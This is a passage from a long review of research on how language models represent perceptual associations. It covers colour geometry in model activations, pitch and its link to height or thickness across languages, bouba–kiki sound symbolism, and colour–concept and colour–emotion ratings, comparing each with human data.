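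The colour ratings produced the colour wheel, and the pitch ratings produced a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together, as they do for Western listeners. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 referred to octaves and frequency ratios. A model trained on some music theory can calculate that 880 Hz is twice 440 Hz and rate the two tones as similar because of it. The ratings therefore can't show whether the model's activations already contained a spiral or whether the model calculated each answer when asked.

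Marjieh and colleagues also had GPT-4 name the 330 chips in English and in Russian, giving it each chip as a colour code. Some difference was inevitable because the two lists of names differed, but the Russian boundaries fell roughly where Russian speakers put them. GPT-4's most common answer was *siniy* (dark blue) for 18 chips and *goluboy* (light blue) for 33. For Russian speakers, the counts were 29 and 26. The codes were the same in both languages, so the different categories must come from the language of the question.

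Many models reproduce the English colour categories less well than GPT-4. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models and found that many failed to reproduce them, including the large Llama 3.3 70B, while Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close. Two others, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, divided the colours more like languages that have very little written text, so they are very unlikely to have copied those divisions.

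Imel and Zaslavsky then attached made-up names to colours at random, had a model extend the names to all 330 chips, and used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. Over successive rounds, the categories became more orderly and more like human ones. So human-like categories don't have to come from imitating a particular language. They may not need much knowledge of colour either. Similar colours have similar coordinates, so a model that just grouped similar numbers would produce fairly orderly categories.

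### From colour codes to a colour wheel

Singh and Chopra looked for these layouts in the activations of four small open models: LLaMA-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. They wrote one short prompt for each domain and changed only the stimulus. They gave colours as codes such as #9B081A, pitches as frequencies in hertz, tastes as names of substances such as quinine, and emotions as ordinary words. For emotions, they asked the model to describe a person who feels that way.

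Singh and Chopra took the activations at the prompt's last token in every layer and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each pair of stimuli. They compared these distances with human data in two ways. Representational similarity analysis gave a rank correlation between the model's distances and people's. For Procrustes analysis, they drew both sets of distances as flat maps, rotated one to fit the other and measured the remaining mismatch. The human data on colours, pitches and tastes came from the collection that Marjieh and colleagues had used. For emotions, they calculated distances from people's ratings of words for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels).

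The layouts were weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle and weaker again towards the end. Colours formed a ring much like the human colour wheel, and the match was closest somewhat before the halfway point. In Qwen the match recovered briefly in the later layers before falling again, which Singh and Chopra could not explain. Pitches formed a smooth arc from low to high that became distorted in later layers. The overall map of tastes matched the human one well, but the similarities between individual pairs did not, and the structure faded quickly. The human taste data cover only ten flavours, or 45 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could change the pairwise score a lot.

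Emotions kept their layout longest, and its match with valence and arousal stayed comparatively stable through the later layers. This might reflect how models handle emotion, but the prompt format could also explain it. The last token of a colour prompt is often only a fragment of the colour code, which the model takes some layers to combine with the rest, whereas an emotion word carries its meaning from the start. The emotion also remains useful for generating every word of the description that follows, which could be why the model retains it. Using colour names instead of codes would make the comparison fairer.

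Singh and Chopra warn that a match with human maps shows a similar organisation, not human-like perception. Their study includes no intervention, so it can't show whether the models use the ring of colours.

### Colour names in many languages

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) reported a less favourable result. They tested five text-only models and PaliGemma2-3B, which also learns from images. Their inputs were 8,521 fairly plain colour descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,364 more inventive ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". They added 122 standard colour chips as a reference.

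They averaged each description's activations over all its tokens and compared the result with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method turns each distance $d_{ij}$ between two colours into a similarity,

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical distance in that space. After subtracting averages and rescaling, it multiplies the model's similarities by CIELAB's, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A total of 1 means that the two patterns are identical, and a total near 0 means that they are unrelated.

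Alignment with CIELAB ranged from about 0.0 to 0.2. For the descriptions, it peaked between layers 0 and 6, where layer 0 is the model's input before any processing, and had fallen by about 80% by the final layer. Peaks were 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", but only 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal".

The researchers measured how similarly the model arranged descriptions of the same colours in two languages. The similarity scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7 and also tended to decrease in later layers. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models organise colour language similarly across languages without having learned how colours look.

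It is not quite fair, though, to compare the higher scores between languages with the scores against CIELAB, because both sets of activations come from the same model and translations share more than a colour. "Dark green" and the Spanish "verde oscuro" both contain a word for darkness, and related languages often share pieces of words. These similarities raise the score between languages but have no counterpart in CIELAB. The difference between descriptions with and without basic colour words is better evidence that the match with vision depends on language, although people would also find it harder to picture the exact colour of "shark skin" than of "bright red".

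### High accuracy with a poor match

Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to classify the descriptions. On one task, the best probe separated warm hues from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is compatible with an alignment of 0.2 or less because the two numbers measure different things.

Suppose a model had only two activations per word, one for warm or cool hue and one for how literary the word is:

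| Word | Hue | Literary |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| scarlet | 1 | 6 |
| blue | −1 | 0 |
| azure | −1 | 6 |

A probe that uses only the hue column sorts all four words correctly. But the distance from "red" to "blue" is 2 and the distance from "red" to "scarlet" is 6, so anyone comparing distances will find that the model arranges colours quite differently from a human observer. Representational similarity analysis and CKA count every difference between two words, including those a probe can ignore because they don't help with its task. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows mathematically that structure irrelevant to a task can dominate both measures, even when two networks do the task equally well.

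The 96.7% is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the probe mostly has to learn vocabulary. It separates descriptions containing "red" or "orange" from those containing "blue" or "green". Loyola and colleagues report that probes did best at the layers where alignment peaked, but the relationship is loose. Of 120 correlations between measures of layout and accuracy on the tasks, 12.5% were statistically significant, and the average strength was 0.38. For Mistral-7B, their robustness check on English descriptions put the alignment peak at layer 0, not layer 6.

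### Why the two 2026 studies differ

Singh and Chopra describe a clear colour wheel, while Loyola and colleagues report a weak match with human vision. Their experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Singh and Chopra | Loyola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | colour codes in a fixed sentence | colour names and descriptions in several languages |
| Activations | last token | average over all tokens |
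| Human reference | similarity data | CIELAB |
| Measures | rank correlation and fit of flat maps | mainly CKA |
| Best layers for colour | early-middle | mostly 0 to 6 |
| Towards the output | match weakens | match drops by about 80% |

The input probably matters most. If the sentence is fixed, two prompts differ almost only in the colour code. Colour descriptions also differ in length, style, rarity and the objects they mention, and these differences add to the distances, as the literary column does in the toy example.

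The type of input could also explain why the best layers differ. A word like "red" already has its associations at layer 0, whereas a model has to combine the parts of a colour code before it can place the colour. Both studies found that the match with human vision weakens towards the output, where the model is preparing to predict the next word.

The choice of token also has a large effect, but its direction varies by model, so testing only one model could mislead. When Loyola and colleagues used the last token, as Singh and Chopra did, peak alignment fell to 0.03 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 in Mistral-7B but rose to 0.24 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B.

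The match also depends on what the model is doing. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models, asked them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene, and averaged the activations over the text the models wrote. The instruction to see moved the captions' layout closer to that of a model trained only on images, and the instruction to hear moved it closer to that of a model trained only on sounds. The instructions did not have this effect on activations from reading the caption alone. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the gain seems to depend on details that suit the scene. Studies that only have a model read a colour name may therefore underestimate how much visual structure it can produce.

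Evidence on whether training on images helps is mixed. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference in two early vision-and-language models. In tests by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4, which also learned from images, improved on the older GPT models by about as much for pitch (.16) as for colour (.15). According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of a study of 4,400 concepts by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini resembled people significantly more than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM did, although these models differ in more than their access to images.

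Language may shape how models represent colours even when the models also process images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) traced 100 hues, evenly spaced on the HSV colour wheel, through such a model and found a loop in which the hues that people call green bunched together. It attributes the bunching to language categories. However, equal steps on that wheel don't look equal to people, and neighbouring greens look particularly alike, so human vision could also account for some of the bunching.

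### How word statistics could produce a circle

A language model can learn to arrange colours in a circle without ever reading that they form one. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose that such shapes follow from a regularity in how often words occur near each other. In their main example, the months, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly on which months they are.

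They measure the association between words $i$ and $j$ by roughly

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The score is positive if the words keep company more often than chance would predict. Simple word embeddings place words so that multiplying two words' coordinates and adding the products approximately gives back this score.

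Take the four seasons, with invented scores from which the average is already gone. Each season scores 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite season. Two coordinates per season are enough to reproduce all of these scores:

$$\text{winter } (\sqrt{2}, 0), \quad \text{spring } (0, \sqrt{2}), \quad \text{summer } (-\sqrt{2}, 0), \quad \text{autumn } (0, -\sqrt{2})$$

For winter and summer, $\sqrt{2} \times (-\sqrt{2}) + 0 \times 0 = -2$, as required. The four points lie evenly spaced around a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple embeddings, if the scores depend only on distance around a cycle, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves of a word's position. The slowest waves form the circle, and faster, smaller ones add ripples to it. A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so it forms an open curve. They also found closely matching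 shapes in the activations of large language models.

They also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from statistics based on English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May" because it is also a verb). Many other words are associated with a season, such as "ski" with winter and "beach" with summer, so the months' positions can be recovered from those words. In van Paridon and Lupyan's experiments, the link between blue and cold remained after a similar deletion because intermediate words like "ice" still connected them.

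Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states. They discuss colour only as a likely further case, so their explanation is still a proposal for the colour wheel. It fits the finding that fastText matched CIELAB almost as well as BERT did. It explains less of what happens inside a language model, where context can change how a word is represented, for instance by separating the red of "Red Army" from the red of a skirt.

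If the proposal holds for colour, the way a model arranges colours reflects both vision and language. People who see orange as close to red use the two words around similar things, such as sunsets, fires and fruit, and a model learns from that usage that the colours are close. The arrangement should then match human vision best where people describe colours plainly and often, and less well where they use colours in set phrases or metaphors. Abdou and colleagues' results on fixed phrases and the stronger match for basic colour words are both consistent with this prediction.

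### What a layout can say about belief

Like other associations, a distance between two colours is neither true nor false. In Abdou and colleagues' data, the nearest neighbours of "violet" in BERT included pink and orange, as they did in CIELAB. This closeness need not mean that BERT represents violet and orange light as having similar wavelengths. People also see violet as fairly close to pink while knowing that it is at the far end of the spectrum from red. A model can likewise learn the colour wheel, a human association that departs from the physics, without getting the physics wrong.

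A shared layout doesn't show that two systems work the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that representational similarity analysis and CKA compare what a simple readout could extract, and that their inventors never meant them to show a shared mechanism. Conversely, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that two simple networks can compute the same function with quite different layouts unless something forces the layouts to match. A poor match with human vision is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge about colour.

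A layout can still show which distinctions are available to a model, and researchers can test whether the model uses them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted curved surfaces to models' activations and to their output probabilities. Steering along the curve in the activations moved the outputs along the matching curve, while steering in a straight line passed through states that the models do not normally enter and produced unnatural outputs. On a colour wheel, the equivalent would be moving from red to green through orange and yellow instead of straight across the middle. If steering around the wheel changed a model's answers about which colours look alike, the wheel would be part of how it answers such questions.

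A probe could separate reds from blues just as well in a model that wrongly ranks red stars as hotter than blue ones, so answers about heat would need a separate test.

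## High and low pitch, and other links between sound and meaning

Pitch is the quality that makes a piccolo sound "higher" than a tuba. It depends mainly on frequency, the number of vibrations per second, so a note at 880 hertz (Hz) sounds higher than one at 440 Hz. "Higher" does not refer to position here, since a violinist can play both notes on the same violin.

The frequency of a stretched string is

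$$f = \frac{1}{2L}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\mu}}$$

where $L$ is the length of the part that vibrates, $T$ is the tension and $\mu$ is the mass per metre. Height above the ground does not appear in the formula. Pressing a cello's A string (220 Hz) at its midpoint halves $L$ and doubles the frequency to 440 Hz. The strings run from beside the player's head down to the bridge, so the cellist's hand has to move towards the floor to play the higher note. Guitars also reverse the words, since the string that sounds lowest is the one nearest the player's face.

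English uses "high" for both frequency and position, so a cellist can move a hand down to play a higher note without contradiction. The conflict with physical fact arises only if someone claims that higher-frequency notes come from higher up or need a higher hand. A test of a model therefore needs separate questions about position.

### Thin notes and thick notes

Speakers of Persian (Farsi), Turkish and a Zapotec language in Mexico call high notes thin and low notes thick. Dolscheid, Shayan and colleagues (2011), in *The Thickness of Musical Pitch*, also list peoples who call high and low notes light and heavy (the Kpelle of Liberia), young and old (the Suyá of the Amazon) or weak and strong (the Bashi of central Africa). "High" is therefore a convention, since other languages use different words. "Thin" and "thick" arguably fit the physics of strings better. A string twice as thick, made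 of the same material, has four times the mass per metre. At the same length and tension, it vibrates half as fast and sounds an octave lower.

Dolscheid and colleagues tested whether these words affect more than speech. They asked 40 Dutch speakers, who call notes high and low, and 40 Persian speakers to listen to tones and sing them back while looking at lines on a screen. Half of each group saw lines at nine heights, and the other half saw lines of nine thicknesses. Every line appeared with each of nine tones, so the lines gave no information about what to sing.

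The lines still affected the singing. Dutch speakers sang slightly higher when the line was higher on the screen, but its thickness had no significant effect. Persian speakers sang slightly lower when the line was thicker, but its height had no significant effect. The difference between the groups was clear (p = .002) and held after the researchers controlled for how well people read music, which could itself link pitch with height because both cultures write higher notes higher on the staff. The Persian speakers lived in the Netherlands, so many of them probably also knew the Dutch or English words for pitch, which would tend to shrink the difference.

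In a second experiment, 60 Dutch speakers spent about 20 minutes completing sentences. Half practised the Persian-style wording, in which a flute sounds "thinner" than a bass, and the others used the ordinary "higher". Everyone then did the singing task with thick and thin lines. Line thickness affected the singing of the first group (p = .003) but not the second. However, the difference between the groups was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .07), so the evidence that language caused the effect is weaker than the evidence that speakers of the two languages differ.

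Spanish and Catalan speakers mostly use *agudo* or *agut* for high notes and keep *alto* or *alt* for height and loudness. *Does Language Influence the Vertical Representation of Auditory Pitch and Loudness?* reports that these speakers still respond faster when the button for "higher pitch" is the upper one, but that the effect is larger in English speakers.

### Do high sounds come from above?

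The link between pitch and height does not come only from language. According to *The unity of sense and mind*, a review of links between the senses, the Kreung people of Cambodia associate pitch with height even though their language does not describe pitch in spatial terms. Babies who cannot yet speak connect pitch with both height and thickness.

The link between high pitch and high position also has some basis in the physical world. Parise, Knorre and Ernst (2014), in *Natural auditory scene statistics shapes human spatial hearing*, recorded natural sounds and found that high-frequency sounds tend to come from above. They conclude that pitch gets its spatial meaning from this regularity. *Spatial Congruity Effects Reveal Metaphorical Thinking, not Polarity Correspondence* adds that people involuntarily raise the larynx and chin, and sometimes the eyebrows, when they produce higher notes.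 It also suggests a way to reconcile the findings on babies with those on Dutch and Persian adults. Children may start with several links between pitch and space, and the one that their language uses most becomes dominant.

The link between pitch and height therefore partly reflects a real regularity, like the link between large objects and low sounds. A model can reasonably guess that an unidentified high-pitched sound in a forest came from above, but it would be wrong to infer that a flute's sound comes from higher up than a tuba's when both players are sitting on the same stage. The cello is a better test because the regularity does not help there.

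### What text-only models learn about sound

GPT-4's ratings of how similar two tones are came close to people's. Singh and Chopra found that small open models arrange frequencies along an arc in their middle layers. Both results concern the order of notes, which a model could get right without linking pitch to height.

In *What Do Language Models Hear?*, Ngo and Kim (2024) looked for more general knowledge of sound by testing whether text-only models represent things that sound alike in similar ways. They trained a linear probe to match a language model's activations for phrases such as "the sound of a harmonica" with numbers that a separate audio model produced from recordings. The training data covered 70 kinds of sound, such as thunder and snare drum. They then gave the probe recordings of 30 other kinds and had it choose the right name from 144.

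Random guessing would put the right name among the top three about 2% of the time. Most of the language models did much better, including old word embeddings, and larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same family. With GPT-2-XL (a 2019 model) and one of the audio models, the probe placed "bass guitar" in the top three for 78% of bass guitar recordings and "female speech" for 93% of recordings of women speaking.

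Categories probably explain much of this success. The training examples for "female speech" included "male speech", and those for "bass guitar" included acoustic and electric guitars. A model that has learned that a bass guitar is a kind of guitar could place it near other guitars without representing how deep it sounds. Ngo and Kim didn't test pitch separately.

Text-only models seem to have a harder time learning how words themselves sound. For *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about sound and gave them to 12 open models. On average, the models answered only 48.7% of the questions about rhyme correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Many failed to say whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme. Lu and colleagues attribute this to learning from text, in which "flour" and "flower" look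 different although they sound the same. GPT-4o answered 90.3% of the questions about speech sounds correctly, so larger models can evidently overcome much of the difficulty, although GPT-4o had also learned from audio.

### Pitch in models that process audio

Models that take recordings as input have more direct information about pitch, but they often use it badly. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on 28 tasks. The best model averaged 53.9%, while two specialised pitch-detection programs averaged 73.2% and 75.2%.

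| Model or program | Names a single note | Says which of two notes is higher | Ranks notes by pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus | 91.6% | 72.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-3.5 Omni Flash | 75.1% | 65.2% | 2.5% |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 36.0% | 51.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% | 71.2% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 50.0% | 7.5% |
| Signal-processing program | 95.8% | 98.5% | 88.3% |
| Basic Pitch (small neural network) | 98.7% | 81.8% | 67.5% |

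Naming notes and comparing their pitch appear to be separate skills in these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro could seldom name a note but often identified the higher of two. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named most single notes correctly but got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong, even though anyone who can name two notes can work out which is higher. The two tasks used different recordings, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

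Some wrong answers seem to come from text. Gemini 3 Flash gave "440" or its nearest equivalent in 78% of its usable answers in hertz, whatever the note. The standard tuning note is 440 Hz, so texts about musical frequencies are likely to mention it. Liessens Dujardin and colleagues suggest that the models' language training produced such patterns. If so, an association from text can affect a model's answer more than the recording it has just processed.

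None of PitchBench's 28 tasks covers where a sound comes from or how a player's hand moves, so the benchmark can't show whether models confuse pitch with height. A question about which way a cellist's hand moves from 220 to 440 Hz could show this. Giving the frequencies avoids the word "higher", whose two meanings the test needs to separate. The shared word also complicates work on a model's internals, because a probe trained on "high" and "low" in text about shelves and ceilings might respond to "high note" only because the word is the same. Testing in Persian would help, since its speakers describe pitch with words for thickness.

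### Bouba, kiki and the models that learn from captions

Sound symbolism is a useful comparison because no physical fact conflicts with it. For example, most people match the made-up word "bouba" with a round shape and "kiki" with a spiky one.

The effect in humans is widespread but varies between languages. In a study of 25 languages, English speakers made each of the expected matches 88% of the time, while Mandarin speakers made them 52% and 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Later work on speech models reuses the study's data.

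In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) found a similar pattern in two models that learn from captioned images. CLIP turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers in a shared space, where a picture lies near a suitable caption. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. The researchers made 648 nonsense words, half from letters that people tend to find sharp (such as "kitaki") and half from letters they tend to find round (such as "bodubo"). They then measured where each word fell along a direction running from ten adjectives such as "plump" to ten such as "spiky".

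For CLIP, a sharp word scored as sharper than a round one in 77% of all possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures made by Stable Diffusion, the figure was 74%. When 100 participants saw one picture generated from "kiki" and one from "bouba", they matched them to the words correctly 73% of the time. With other nonsense words, 75 participants were correct only 55% of the time.

The made-up words' resemblance to real words explains at least some of this. Stable Diffusion drew something like a doughnut for "donudo" and something like a hexagon for "hexahe". The training captions contained little about the bouba–kiki experiment itself, so the models probably learned the pattern from the spelling of ordinary words for round and sharp things.

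Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about CLIP. They used 17 pairs of shapes that differed only in whether the outline was curved or jagged, and counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both shapes. CLIP matched both roughly 80% of the time with adjectives such as "spiky", but performed mostly at chance with nonsense words.

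They also used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of a picture contributed most to a match. When a picture has a round shape on one side and a jagged shape on the other, CLIP should rely more on the round side for "bouba" and more on the jagged side for "kiki". The rate at which it did both was not reliably above the 25% expected by chance. The parts that contributed most were often the middle of a shape or the background, which have no edges that distinguish round from jagged.

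The two results conflict less than they appear to. Alper and Averbuch-Elor's test of CLIP compared nonsense words with adjectives, using only text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues required the model to match a nonsense word with a picture of an unfamiliar shape. A model could link the spelling "kitaki" with the word "spiky" and still fail to link it with a drawing of a spiky shape. The strict scoring also makes a weak tendency hard to detect, especially since CLIP kept choosing the same few nonsense words regardless of the picture. The two groups also used different versions of CLIP.

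Japanese provides better evidence about what the first method measures. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe a replication by Iida and Funakura (2024) that found no bouba–kiki effect in Japanese models. Japanese speakers, however, showed the strongest effect of the 25 language groups. In Japanese vocabulary, "p", a sharp sound in the usual experiments, often occurs in words for round things, such as *pocha-pocha* (chubby) and *puyo-puyo* (fat). The models seem to have followed the vocabulary rather than people's intuitions about the sound.

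### Words that imitate their meaning

Text-only models can also invent words whose form hints at their meaning. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 invented words in a fictional tribe's language for 68 ordinary meanings, such as "looana" for movement, once with instructions in Czech and once in German. The researchers showed 672 Czech and German speakers two meanings and two invented words at a time and asked them to match the words to the meanings.

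People were right 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the group and the set of words, while guessing would score 50%. In an earlier study, Czech speakers scored only 57% to 61% on real words from Turkish, Japanese and Hindi. GPT-4, which had invented the words, scored 75% and 80% on the two sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not, did at least as well. Length was one of the best clues, particularly for the models, because a short invented word usually stood for a meaning that also has a short word in Czech or German. A model can learn that from written text without any knowledge of sound.

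In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied real words of this kind on a much larger scale. They collected 8,052 words that imitate sounds or sensations, such as "boom", from English, French, Japanese and Korean, and added 2,930 made-up words. They gave four models each word as ordinary text, phonetic symbols or synthetic speech, and had them choose between two qualities, such as sharp and round. The models' average scores beat the baseline on 16 of the 19 pairs for the real words and on 13 for the made-up ones.

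The result for made-up words is more convincing because the answers counted as correct came from earlier ratings by people. For the real words, language models had supplied those answers from dictionary definitions, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also being tested. The models did relatively well with audio on big versus small and fast versus slow, but relied more on text for sharp versus round. Spelling therefore seems to have been the better source for the association behind bouba and kiki, even when a recording was available.

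Jeong and colleagues also examined attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Attention lets a model draw on other tokens when it computes the activations for one token, and the attention weights indicate how much it draws on each. For every speech sound in a word, the researchers compared the weights connecting it to the two possible answers. If an answer's share of the weight is 0.5, both answers got equal weight.

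For made-up words, the answer that fitted the sound got an average attention share of 0.523 in phonetic symbols and 0.506 in audio. For real words, the shares were 0.507 in symbols and 0.501 in audio. The pattern makes sense linguistically, as "p" and "k" leaned towards "sharp" and "m" and "n" towards "round". But the shares are only slightly above 0.5, and the researchers measured them only when the model had answered correctly, which probably raised them. Attention weights also don't show that these sounds caused the answer. Patching in the activations of a different speech sound would test that better.

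### Bouba and kiki in recorded speech

People respond to how a word sounds, so the closest comparison uses recordings of real speakers. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, tested eight models that process speech. In the main experiment, each model heard 536 nonsense words, read aloud by one woman, and rated how rounded and how pointed each one sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the two ratings into one score,

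$$\text{roundness} = \frac{\text{rounded} + (8 - \text{pointed})}{2}$$

and correlated it with ratings by people.

The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached a correlation of .470 with human ratings. The ceiling was .843, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the listeners, corrected for the split. Three of the eight models showed no significant correlation. People's judgements depended most on spectral tilt, which is how quickly a sound's energy falls off from low to high frequencies. Similarity in spectral tilt correlated at .431 with how people grouped the words. No model's grouping correlated above .104 with any of the ten acoustic properties measured.

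Four of the models also accepted images, and their ratings of 90 shapes correlated with people's at .94 to .97, so the weakness was not in recognising shapes. Tsai and colleagues then examined Qwen3-Omni with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into output probabilities as if it were the last layer. The model's ratings of round and pointed shapes separated from about the 40th layer for pictures, but hardly separated at any layer for spoken words. The logit lens can miss information that a layer holds in another form, so a trained probe might still find some separation for spoken words.

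Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" and "kiki" to the expected shapes 100% of the time, averaged over ten languages, while people did so 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki". But on the 536 less familiar words, its correlation with people was only .392. Tsai and colleagues think the model may have recognised the two famous words and used what it had learned about them.

If they are right, Gemini's perfect score is due more to knowledge that people call bouba round than to an association of its own between sounds and shapes. The two can lead to the same answer on famous examples but different answers on new ones. Simple response habits can also mimic the effect. MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" round on 90% of trials, which resembles human responses, but it also called "kiki" round on 84%.

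### Which associations text carries

The studies suggest that text carries an association between sound and meaning to the extent that the association shows up in vocabulary. Spelling records roughly which speech sounds a word contains, so a model can learn that words for spiky things often contain a "k". Spelling doesn't record spectral tilt, so a model has to learn about it from recordings, and current training seems to do little to encourage this. Where a language's vocabulary goes against people's intuitions, as with the Japanese "p", models appear to follow the vocabulary.

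Research on blind people is consistent with this. They largely agree with sighted people that blue is cold, but studies that Alper and Averbuch-Elor cite found that blind people's associations between spoken words and shapes they felt were weaker or absent. People seldom write about how round a word sounds, so a blind person or a text-only model has less to learn from.

On this account, English text should convey the link between pitch and height particularly well, because "high" and "low" are the ordinary English words for pitch. A model that learned mainly from Persian should link pitch more strongly with thickness. A model that knows both languages might, like Dolscheid and colleagues' singers, favour the link that matches the language of the question. Its answer about which way the cellist's hand moves should be the same in both languages.

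## Colour and emotion, and how they affect a model's judgements

English speakers associate blue with sadness, red with anger and green with envy. Emotions have no physical colour, so a model that makes these associations doesn't contradict any physical fact. It can still make a mistake if an association affects an unrelated answer, such as by judging a review more favourably because some of the words are green.

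### Ratings of colours and concepts

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's colour associations with people's in finer detail than colour names allow. The study covered 71 colours, spread across CIELAB space, and 70 concepts, including "angry", "carrot", "justice" and "beside". For the human data, 720 American students looked at a word and a coloured square and moved a slider to show how strongly they associated the two. GPT-4 received each colour as a code and rated the association from 0 to 1.

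For each concept, the researchers correlated GPT-4's ratings of the 71 colours with the students' average ratings. The mean correlation was .71, or .73 when they averaged ten answers to each question. For comparison, the ratings from two random halves of the students correlated at .93. GPT-4's correlations ranged from .08 on its worst concept to .93 on its best. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, averaged .80 when it got both the code and a coloured square.

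GPT-4 did better on concrete concepts such as "carrot" than on abstract ones, but this was mostly because concrete concepts tend to have a few strongly associated colours. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this using entropy. Scale a concept's ratings so that they add up to 1, and write $p_i$ for the share that goes to colour $i$. The entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With only three colours, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a concept an entropy of 0.92, and shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an entropy of 1.57. GPT-4 matched people best on concepts with low entropy, which were also the ones people agreed on most. After the researchers took this into account, whether a concept was abstract made no significant difference. "Love" is abstract but has a few strong colours, and GPT-4 did well on it.

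Part of this result is probably a statistical artefact. If the students' ratings of "leisure" hardly differ from one colour to the next, most of the remaining variation is noise, so no model's ratings could correlate well with theirs.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether people could use the model's associations. They used GPT-4V's ratings to colour unlabelled bar charts, then asked 93 students to identify which of four concepts each bar represented. The students were right 81% of the time, compared with 66% for other students in an earlier experiment with charts based on human ratings. The two groups took part years apart, so the colours may not explain the whole difference, but the model's associations were clearly good enough for people to understand.

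GPT-4 was prompted to act as an expert on colour associations and to rate only how strongly a colour and a concept go together. A high rating for "angry" and red correctly reflects that people associate the two. The ratings don't show how GPT-4 represents the actual colour of anything.

The model could have learned these associations without seeing colours, because web page code contains colour codes close to ordinary text. Images still seem to help, at least in small models. A text-only Qwen model averaged a little under .4, while a same-sized version that also accepts images reached .50.

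### Metaphors and opposite colours

A harder test is whether a model can use its colour associations as well as report them. *Statistical or embodied*, a 2025 study by Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, compared GPT-3.5 with colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults and professional painters. According to Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?*, more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose which of a dozen colours best and worst matched words such as "shame", "math" and the invented "gricker". The researchers put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times.

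For each term, 20% to 40% of the people in each human group picked the same colour, compared with 8% expected by chance. Both the people and the model most often chose blue for "math". For "gricker", people chose grey and the model overwhelmingly chose green. Both colour names begin with "gr", as "gricker" does, so spelling may have influenced the answers.

GPT-3.5's answers were very consistent, but they differed from those of both human groups more than the two groups differed from each other. Consistency means less for the model than for people, because the researchers asked the same model repeatedly, while the human answers came from hundreds of men.

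The model did worse when it had to reverse an association. When asked for the opposite of the colour of "math", people most often chose pink and GPT-3.5 purple. Guilbeault called its answers to such questions "often nonsensical". This example hardly supports that, since pink and purple are neighbours and neither is the standard opposite of blue on a colour wheel. The abstract of *Statistical or embodied* makes the more general criticism that GPT often failed to answer coherently when asked to invert its own associations.

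GPT-3.5 also had trouble with unfamiliar metaphors. In *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, McNulty (2025) reports that the model explained "a very pink party" by saying that people often associate pink with happiness, love and kindness. It had more difficulty with "the meeting made him burgundy", which might make a reader picture a face darkening with anger. Painters interpreted new metaphors better than the other groups, and people in general referred to sensory experience more often than the model did.

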